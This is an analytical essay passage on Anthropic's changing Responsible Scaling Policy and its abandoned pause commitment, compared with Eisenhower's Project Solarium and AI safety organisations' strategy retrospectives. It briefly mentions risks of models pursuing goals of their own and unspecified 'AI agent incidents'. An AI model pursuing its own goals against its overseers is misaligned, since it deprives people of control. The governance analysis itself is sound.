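The policy did contain an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, quotes both versions of it. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

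Version 2, from October 2024, required much less. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

The 2023 exception required something close to a global catastrophe, whereas the 2024 exception required only a competitor with weaker safeguards, which is fairly normal in a competitive industry. From then on, Anthropic's promise to pause depended on what its rivals did. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many more people will have read that opening than the exception.

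Version 2 was stricter in another way. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. But the company also stopped naming the tests in advance, because they went out of date too quickly. Results on the list of survival tasks now led only to a closer look at the model and no longer triggered stricter safeguards.

### Ready in time

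In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that its models would help people with basic training make biological or similar weapons. The safeguards were ready, so it did not have to pause.

Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who came to Anthropic after taking leave from Open Philanthropy, worked on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that many parts of the company had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into the products and keep their running costs low, other staff had to handle customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same filters. He doubts that busy people would have done all this without a public goal that the company's leaders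 supported, but he is less sure that it was worth so much effort.

On 14 May Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its level 3 security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not call for protection against insiders. Karnofsky adds that some staff had thought the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. They may both be right, but because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it had to meet it, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the change was a sensible correction or just convenient.

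### Version 3.0

By early 2026 the next thresholds were getting close. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that this was becoming hard to rule out and relied on more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. (It had already chosen to publish a report on that risk for this model.)

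Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, removing that threshold and the general promise to pause. The February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but stronger ones, such as security that could stop most states from stealing a model, became recommendations.

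Two narrower promises to delay remain. If Anthropic is about to have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level of capability can make such arguments, it will wait until its safeguards are as good as theirs. Both promises depend on knowing what is happening inside other companies, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know.

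The company now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, such as keeping central records of all its important development work and having AI check those records for problems. It says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. By April it had met two of them.

Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company estimates the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also review safeguards it changed, goals it missed, and decisions it made between reports to start using powerful models internally. This gives the company a scheduled time to ask whether to continue, a question it might otherwise keep putting off when busy. If an internal model is significantly more dangerous than any Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company has 30 days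 to publish an analysis. But the schedule doesn't require Anthropic to stop if it concludes that the risk is unacceptably high, and it could carry on provided that it says so.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and did not restore the promise to pause. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps to choose its directors. In July Anthropic reduced the group of employees who must see the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

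It also kept redefining the threshold for automated AI research:

| Version | Date | What a model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same, as two separate thresholds |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Double the pace of progress in AI's overall abilities, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
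| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replace all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly be a large part of why progress has doubled |

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and it reasons that a trend like this might simply continue. It admits that the starting point has been difficult to define.

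### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading company does. If one paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

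Karnofsky gives a fuller argument. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a disinterested judge, but he is more open than the company about what went wrong. In 2023 he had helped METR develop the idea of such policies. They had expected tests to show when AI became dangerous, giving a company evidence it could use to persuade governments. Instead there turned out to be a wide grey zone. More than nine months after activating the level 3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, but it couldn't show that the risk was low either.

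A company that paused in the grey zone would have little evidence to justify its decision. Karnofsky expected that people would think it deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thought that a company near the front of the field has more influence when it calls for everyone to slow down.

Karnofsky also argues that the promise made it harder to assess models honestly. Meeting the next level of security might have required a pause of years, so deciding that a model had crossed the threshold for it would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also saw that staff had lost the previous year's urgency because they could not see how to meet the new goals. He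 suggests that a runner similarly goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record.

This pressure is a serious problem for any kill criterion with a severe penalty. If the people who decide whether the condition has been met also bear the penalty, a harsher penalty makes them less likely to admit that it has. Anthropic could have given the decision to somebody else. Instead it reduced the penalty, which probably does make its reports more honest but also makes them matter less.

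### The critics and GovAI

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, because the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. On LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. He thought a pause had always depended mainly on whether Anthropic's leaders wanted one, since they could change the policy if they didn't. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work.

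Karnofsky accepts part of this. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he holds the company responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. He denies that it could revise the policy whenever it liked, saying that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and that it had taken a year of hard work. To people who said they had relied on the promise, he replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

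A year of work is a stronger obstacle than most kill criteria have. But it held only while the promise was easy to keep. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have been impossible, so nobody found out whether the promise would have made it pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, asked people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wanted to give him credit, but asked where he had said it beforehand. Anyone who doubts a company's promise now could make their prediction easier to check later by writing down a probability and a date.

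Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. But they had already thought a pause unlikely. In their view, the company could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and later used the escape clause, or admitted that it would not pause. They prefer the last option, and they value the risk reports. They still wanted firmer promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

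They also point out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In June it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

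### Three delays

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law to slow AI development and announced some steps the company was taking on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that this was less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

| Delay | Purpose | When it ends | Who can end it |
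|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the next model | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | After at least six weeks, in January, or later if needed | Anthropic |
| General release of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse | When the filters have improved enough | Anthropic |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on improving AI's abilities | A first step towards a limit on AI improving itself | 14 days after training | Anthropic, which calls it an experiment |

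The training delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic had decided, without an incident prompting it, that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time. This is close to what the 2023 policy promised, except that the standard is private and nothing obliged the company to apply it.

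One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities work to safety, and believed that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have given up little or none of its lead. None of them could check, though METR evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

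In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Anthropic has now chosen to slow down a little without a policy requiring it. This supports his view that a company can act well without binding itself, but six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the years he had in mind.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay in training pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

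The two numbers measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to one training run. Research continues during that delay, so the researchers presumably have better methods when the run begins and make up most of the lost time. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over research, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland's group estimates that this repeated wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

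These estimates cover only dates, not what the company does with the time. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it prevents a theft of the weights, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as before, whereas a year's delay would not improve safety if the team achieved nothing during it. The estimates also leave out any effect on other companies or on Congress.

A rough calculation shows how a short delay differs from stopping altogether. One of the readers suggested that things might go well 80% of the time if Anthropic leads and 60% of the time if somebody else does. Suppose that each is equally likely to lead (this figure and the next are invented). The risk of disaster is then

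0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

If Anthropic stopped for good, the risk would rise to 40%. A six-week delay that lowered its chance of leading from 50% to 45% would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk from Anthropic's own models from 20% to below about 18%. So even someone who accepts the company's case against stopping could support quite a few delays of this size.

The calculation depends heavily on the belief that Anthropic is twice as safe as its rivals, and staff at other companies may believe the same about their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, so his group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

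### Would it have stopped anyone?

A kill criterion needs a measurable trigger, an independent judge, a penalty for overriding it and a fair way to revise it. Anthropic's trigger was clearest in 2023, when one condition was success at half of a list of tasks. The company had reasons to drop this test, since an ability that looked alarming in 2023 might turn out not to be dangerous. The commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is much vaguer, though. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but no one outside the company could tell when that belief had changed.

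The 14-day wait has the best trigger of the recent measures. It applies to every model that advances the frontier, although Anthropic still decides which models those are. Nobody has to announce that a model is dangerous to start the wait, which removes most of the pressure that Karnofsky described.

Anthropic has always decided for itself whether to pause. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report and decide what follows from it. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too. This check is useful because it applies when the company might use competition as an excuse. The law Amodei proposes would move the decision outside the company by letting a government block a release or a training run.

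METR's original proposal was meant to make it embarrassing for a company to override its promise. A company that used an escape clause would have told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never used the clause. It rewrote the policy instead, which lost it some people's trust but required no such admission. Karnofsky doubts that the admission would have alarmed anyone. He may be right, but Anthropic would have found it harder to make than an announcement about a better policy.

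The revision process was the weakest part. The chief executive and the same officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and a new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. The company could instead publish any change that loosens the policy six months before it applies, and require the Trust's consent. Karnofsky wishes version 3.0 had come much sooner, because the old rules were distorting the company's work every day. But it took a year to write, and a public draft halfway through would have given people who relied on the promise time to object or find another job while the promise was still in force.

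## Strategy reviews: Eisenhower's Project Solarium and the retrospectives of AI safety organisations

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy several times, usually starting from the previous version. People can improve a plan this way for years without asking whether a different plan would be better. To answer that, they need another plan to compare it with. In the summer of 1953, the American government compared three plans in a secret exercise called Project Solarium.

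### Three policies towards the Soviet Union

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, while American soldiers were still fighting in Korea. The previous administration had spent heavily on containment, the policy of stopping Soviet power from spreading. *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) puts defence at 68% of federal spending in 1952.

Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, believed that time was on the Soviet side and wanted a harder line. Eisenhower disagreed. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) reports that they discussed it on 8 May in the White House solarium, and that Eisenhower called for a study of the options instead of overruling Dulles.

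Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, wrote down the design the next day. Three teams would each take one policy and prepare it "in the same spirit that an advocate works up a case":

- Team A would continue containment, strengthen America's allies and wait for Soviet power to decline.
- Team B would draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if the Soviet Union crossed it.
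- Team C would try to push back Soviet control of other countries, using political pressure, covert action and military means.

A separate panel wrote the teams' instructions. Cutler wanted every plan to cover the troops, money and casualties involved, a timetable, relations with allies and what Congress would have to do. These shared requirements made the plans easier to compare and made it harder for a team to win by promising everything without saying what it would take.

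Each team had seven members. George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised containment, led Team A, although Dulles had dismissed him from the State Department. Eisenhower (1953), in *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, asked to borrow officers and staff for about six weeks from 10 June. They were to work full time at the National War College in Washington, under the cover story that they were reviewing national security education.

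The plan attached to Eisenhower's memorandum called for frequent joint sessions, so that each team would know what the others were doing. Smith and colleagues write that the teams worked independently until they presented their arguments, but Cutler recalled that the teams knew one another's views well after six weeks together. An organisation with one small office could therefore copy the method without keeping its teams apart.

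### The presentations

Cutler's *Memorandum for the Record* describes how he and Eisenhower planned the day. Eisenhower set aside all of 16 July, starting at 8:30 a.m. Each team would have two hours, and everyone would hold questions until the end, because Eisenhower didn't want questions to the first team to use up the others' time.

About 60 people attended, including the vice president, the heads of the armed forces and the director of the CIA. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) include Cutler's notes of what Eisenhower said afterwards. He thought the only thing worse than losing a global war would be winning one, because no individual freedom would be left. He also warned that a government which demanded too much of its people for too long would need more and more controls, and would destroy the liberty it was trying to protect.

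Eisenhower thought the similarities between the three plans mattered more than the differences, and asked the teams to combine the best features into one policy. They refused. Teams A and C in particular disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, and they expected a merger to produce a watered-down compromise. Some members were also tired and had other commitments. Cutler wrote that the president "seemed very put out" and left it to him to work out what to do.

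The council's staff summarised the three plans, and its planning board used them to draft a policy, NSC 162/2, which the council adopted on 29 October. Smith and colleagues praise Solarium for reaching a presidential decision in just over six weeks, but turning the presentations into a policy took another fifteen weeks.

### What Solarium changed

NSC 162/2 kept containment as the basic policy and relied heavily on nuclear weapons, which cost less than large armies. The National Security Council (1953) listed a Solarium memo among the paper's references. The historian William Pickett, whose request led to the release of the teams' reports in 1985, found that the council's staff had combined ideas from all three teams in a summary written in July 1953. They took building up strong allies from Team A, a publicly declared line from Team B and some limited offensive actions from Team C.

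The policy also had other sources. The military chiefs carried out their own study and argued with the Treasury about money after the teams had finished. Team A's plan was not cheap. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (Lay, 1953) gives the team's estimate as about $40 billion a year in the long run, or somewhat more, with taxes staying at least as high as they were. The National Park Service quotes the treasury secretary, George Humphrey, as wanting to do less and spend less. So although containment won, the concern with cost that shaped the new policy seems to have come mostly from outside the winning team.

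Some historians doubt that the contest was open. Hudson quotes Richard Immerman, who generally admires Eisenhower's methods, as saying that Eisenhower "stacked the deck". Immerman thinks Eisenhower chose Kennan over a more hawkish candidate and put Andrew Goodpaster, an officer he trusted, on Team C to moderate it. Goodpaster said the same about his own appointment. The planners also dropped a fourth option, preventive war, early on, and no team had the job of arguing for better relations with the Soviet Union.

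Others question the results. H. W. Brands argues that Team B never made clear where its line was, and that the new policy ran into trouble as the Soviet Union built more nuclear weapons. Campbell Craig gives more weight to Eisenhower's later private decisions. Ionut Popescu points out that defence costs kept rising, which Eisenhower had wanted to prevent. A History News Network review of a largely favourable book finds it sometimes unclear how far NSC 162/2 guided later decisions.

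If Eisenhower already preferred containment, Solarium may have changed his colleagues' minds more than his own. Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, thought Eisenhower wanted officials to hear the arguments and then hear him settle the matter. Goodpaster said that once the administration had a single controlling idea, the president no longer needed to influence every decision. That would save a leader a lot of time, but it doesn't mean the strategy was better than the one he would have chosen in May.

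Solarium's reputation also grew long after the event, when historians began to praise it in the 1980s. By then they could read the documents and had a higher opinion of Eisenhower in general. His administration never repeated the exercise, and no later president is known to have held another. Congress borrowed the format for a cybersecurity commission it set up in 2019, which also compared three strategies. One admired example isn't enough to show that three teams make better policy than a good committee would.

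### What to copy

Each of Solarium's teams had to propose a strategy the president could choose. A red team can do its job just by finding faults in the current plan. But every plan has faults, and leaders can accept all the criticism and still carry on with the plan because they have nothing better.

The experimental evidence for this is weaker than its appeal suggests, since Schwenk found no clear advantage in preparing a complete counter-plan over simply criticising the original plan. But the fast-deciding computer firms that Eisenhardt studied did compare several options at once. For a major decision, a second plan is probably worth preparing, and a third only if somebody believes in it.

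The temporary postings may be the most useful part of Solarium for an organisation under sustained urgency. Its members had no other work for six weeks, so they never had to choose between the review and the next deadline.

Eisenhower's attendance also mattered. He spent little time on the project otherwise, but he reserved a whole day to hear three cases and discuss them, so nobody had to wonder whether he had considered them, as people still do about the notes from Israel's devil's advocate. A leader who already has a favourite plan can use such a day merely to appear open to the others. This would at least be easier to notice afterwards if the leader wrote down beforehand which plan they favoured, how likely they thought it was to be the best, and what would change their mind.

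Solarium's presentations had a set date and slipped by only about two weeks. The final policy seems to have had no deadline, and it took the longest. An organisation should therefore set a date for the decision as well as for the presentations.

The five evaluators could run a small version of Project Solarium in one week. Two would plan a year of short evaluations and two a year of inventing better tests. Each pair would state who does what, how much it costs and what should have happened by June. On Friday the leader and a board member would hear both plans and choose one.

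### Reviews by AI safety organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has published an unusually long series of strategy updates. In 2017 it began researching ways to build AI that people could understand and direct more easily than neural networks. It kept most of this work private. In its December 2020 update, MIRI reported that the project had largely failed. Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

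MIRI published updates fairly regularly, so this one didn't need a crisis to prompt it. The evidence was about three and a half years of results that its own researchers found disappointing. Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the theory, and outsiders couldn't help much because they had not seen the work. Still, few organisations admit so directly that their main project has failed.

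MIRI announced a larger change in January 2024, putting policy first, public communication second and technical research third. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they saw that politicians and the public had become much more willing to discuss the danger. Events outside the institute therefore played a large part. The change came three years after MIRI had given up on its previous main project, which suggests that an organisation can recognise a failed strategy long before it has a new one.

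Open Philanthropy also took several years to change its mind about the risks from AI. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and advised against funding it. In 2015 his team investigated the risks and talked to researchers in the field, and in 2016 it made them a major priority. Karnofsky then published an essay on three important issues he had changed his mind about, including this one. Much of the evidence came from a deliberate investigation rather than a crisis.

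80,000 Hours published annual reviews for many years and keeps a public list of its mistakes. It announced its largest recent change separately, in March 2025, when it decided to focus mainly on helping the world prepare for AI as capable as humans, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. Developments in AI prompted the change. The evidence for it was mostly forecasts and staff judgment, since nobody could yet measure whether the new focus would do more good. Some readers worried that people who cared about other problems would lose a good source of career advice.

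Failure can also force a review. *Retrospective* offers lessons from AISafety.com, a startup that tried to work on alignment and failed. A founder has less reason to protect the plan after a failure, but can no longer change it, so other people have to use the lessons.

A retrospective can cover the year's events without reviewing the organisation's strategy. *AI in 2025*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes how AI's capabilities and risks changed that year. This is good preparation for a strategy review, but an organisation can update its knowledge of the field every year without asking whether it should do anything differently.

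These cases probably overrepresent reviews that led to a change of direction, because organisations have more reason to publish a review when they have a change to explain. Most internal reviews are not public, and some organisations may never have held one. A historian in 1970 who looked for strategy reviews under Eisenhower would have found a magazine article and a few pages about Solarium, but none of the teams' reports. The public record therefore can't show how often AI safety organisations review their strategies or how often a review changes anything.

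### Two retrospectives on the whole field

In 2026 two writers looked back at the AI safety field's strategy. *Have we already lost?* describes what its author understood the field's plan to be in mid-2024. Companies would promise to slow down if their models became dangerous, which would give researchers more time. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful, and use them to solve the remaining problems.

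By early 2026 the author had grown more pessimistic. Many of the policy plans had failed and AI was improving faster than expected. Some ambitious technical research had not succeeded, and the political situation was bad in the United States and abroad. The author also thought the field had bet almost everything on Anthropic and lost its independence.

The author's answer to the question in the title was still no. Improvised methods of aligning AI were working better than expected, Anthropic seemed more likely to take and keep the lead, and governments outside the United States might have more influence than the author had thought. The author wrote the series very quickly, at a writing residency, and some of it soon became outdated. After the AI agent incidents that July, the good results from improvised methods were less reassuring.

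One reader objected that this had been the plan of one group around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others had deliberately worked on different plans. Another thought it was a mistake to define losing as the community losing control, since other people might still steer events. If the first reader is right that the field never had a single plan, the failure of this one is weaker evidence about organisations that were doing something else.

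Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a harsher conclusion in *What just happened?*, a series that covers a longer period. He argues that people working on alignment meant to make AI safer faster than they made it more capable, but mostly did the opposite, while some of them became powerful. He blames a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that something bad is inevitable, conclude that their contribution hardly matters, and make it happen sooner.

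*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes four current strategies that he thinks repeat old mistakes:

- persuading the US government to take very powerful AI much more seriously
- doing alignment research that closely resembles work on making AI more capable, especially building AI that does alignment research
- trusting Anthropic too much, as people had once trusted OpenAI
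- giving up clear thinking about politics in order to fit in

The most serious objection from Ngo's readers was that making AI more capable may have been much easier than making it safe. In that case, the result could have been equally bad under any realistic strategy, and it is unclear that anyone made a mistake. Another reader argued that the world is better off with a leading AI company that worries about AI taking over, and asked for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

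Ngo is right that people who achieve the opposite of their aim should examine how they chose their strategy. But to show that they chose badly, he has to show that they could have done better. He would have liked more fundamental science, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal reasoners would behave. An early contributor to that subject replied that the work was great fun but had little to do with aligning the AI that companies are now building.

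In another dispute, a reader thought Ngo was too easy on MIRI, which had once planned to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. The reader cited a plan from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction and what a former employee had said. Despite its record of updates, MIRI had left this unclear, and a sentence saying when it dropped the old plan could have settled the argument.

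Landau-Taylor (2025) had already made Ngo's main charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, which argued that safety activists had sped up AI development and were about to do so again. The article treated the field as one coalition, and a reader on LessWrong doubted that a field so large and uncertain could or should have a single plan.

A retrospective on the whole field can't work like Solarium because nobody has the authority to hear the arguments and choose. One of the two writers counts Anthropic's possible lead as a reason for hope, while the other lists trust in Anthropic as a mistake. To get more from this disagreement than a comment thread can, a large funder could pay each side to write a full plan for the funder's next year of grants, hear both plans on the same day and publish its decision.

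### How often to review

An organisation that rarely reviews its strategy can follow a bad plan for years. One that reviews it constantly has less time to carry out any plan. Suppose a review takes half a month of everyone's time, conditions change about once every two years, and after a change the old plan is worth only half as much until the next review. On average the organisation notices a change halfway between two reviews, so the losses look like this:

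| Time between reviews | Lost to reviewing | Lost to an outdated plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| 3 months | 17% | 3% | 20% |
| 6 months | 8% | 6% | 15% |
| 12 months | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| 24 months | 2% | 25% | 27% |

The best interval is √(2 × 0.5 × 24 / 0.5), or about seven months. If conditions changed every six months, as they sometimes seem to in AI, it would be about three and a half months. The numbers are invented, but they show that the exact interval hardly matters within a reasonable range. Reviewing once a year is only slightly worse than reviewing every six months, but skipping a year is much worse.

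The table leaves out the chance that a review ends a good plan by mistake. A good plan may have little to show for its first year, and a nervous team may drop it. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending a good plan, and the mistakes are independent, the plan has an 81% chance of surviving a year with two reviews but only a 28% chance of surviving a year with twelve. MIRI's private research might have deserved its three and a half years even though it failed, because nobody could have judged an attempt at new foundations after three months.

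Scheduled reviews can also become paperwork. In *On Strategy and Strategic Planning*, Owens argues that much American strategic planning is now nearly useless because its procedures became routine, citing legally required documents as an example.

An organisation can limit both problems by listing the few assumptions that must stay true for its plan to make sense and having somebody spend an hour every month checking them. It then reviews the full plan only once a year, or sooner if an assumption fails. For anyone following the 2024 plan, the list would have included the assumption that AI companies would keep their promises to pause. Anthropic dropped its promise on 24 February 2026, so the next monthly check would have triggered a full review by the end of March.
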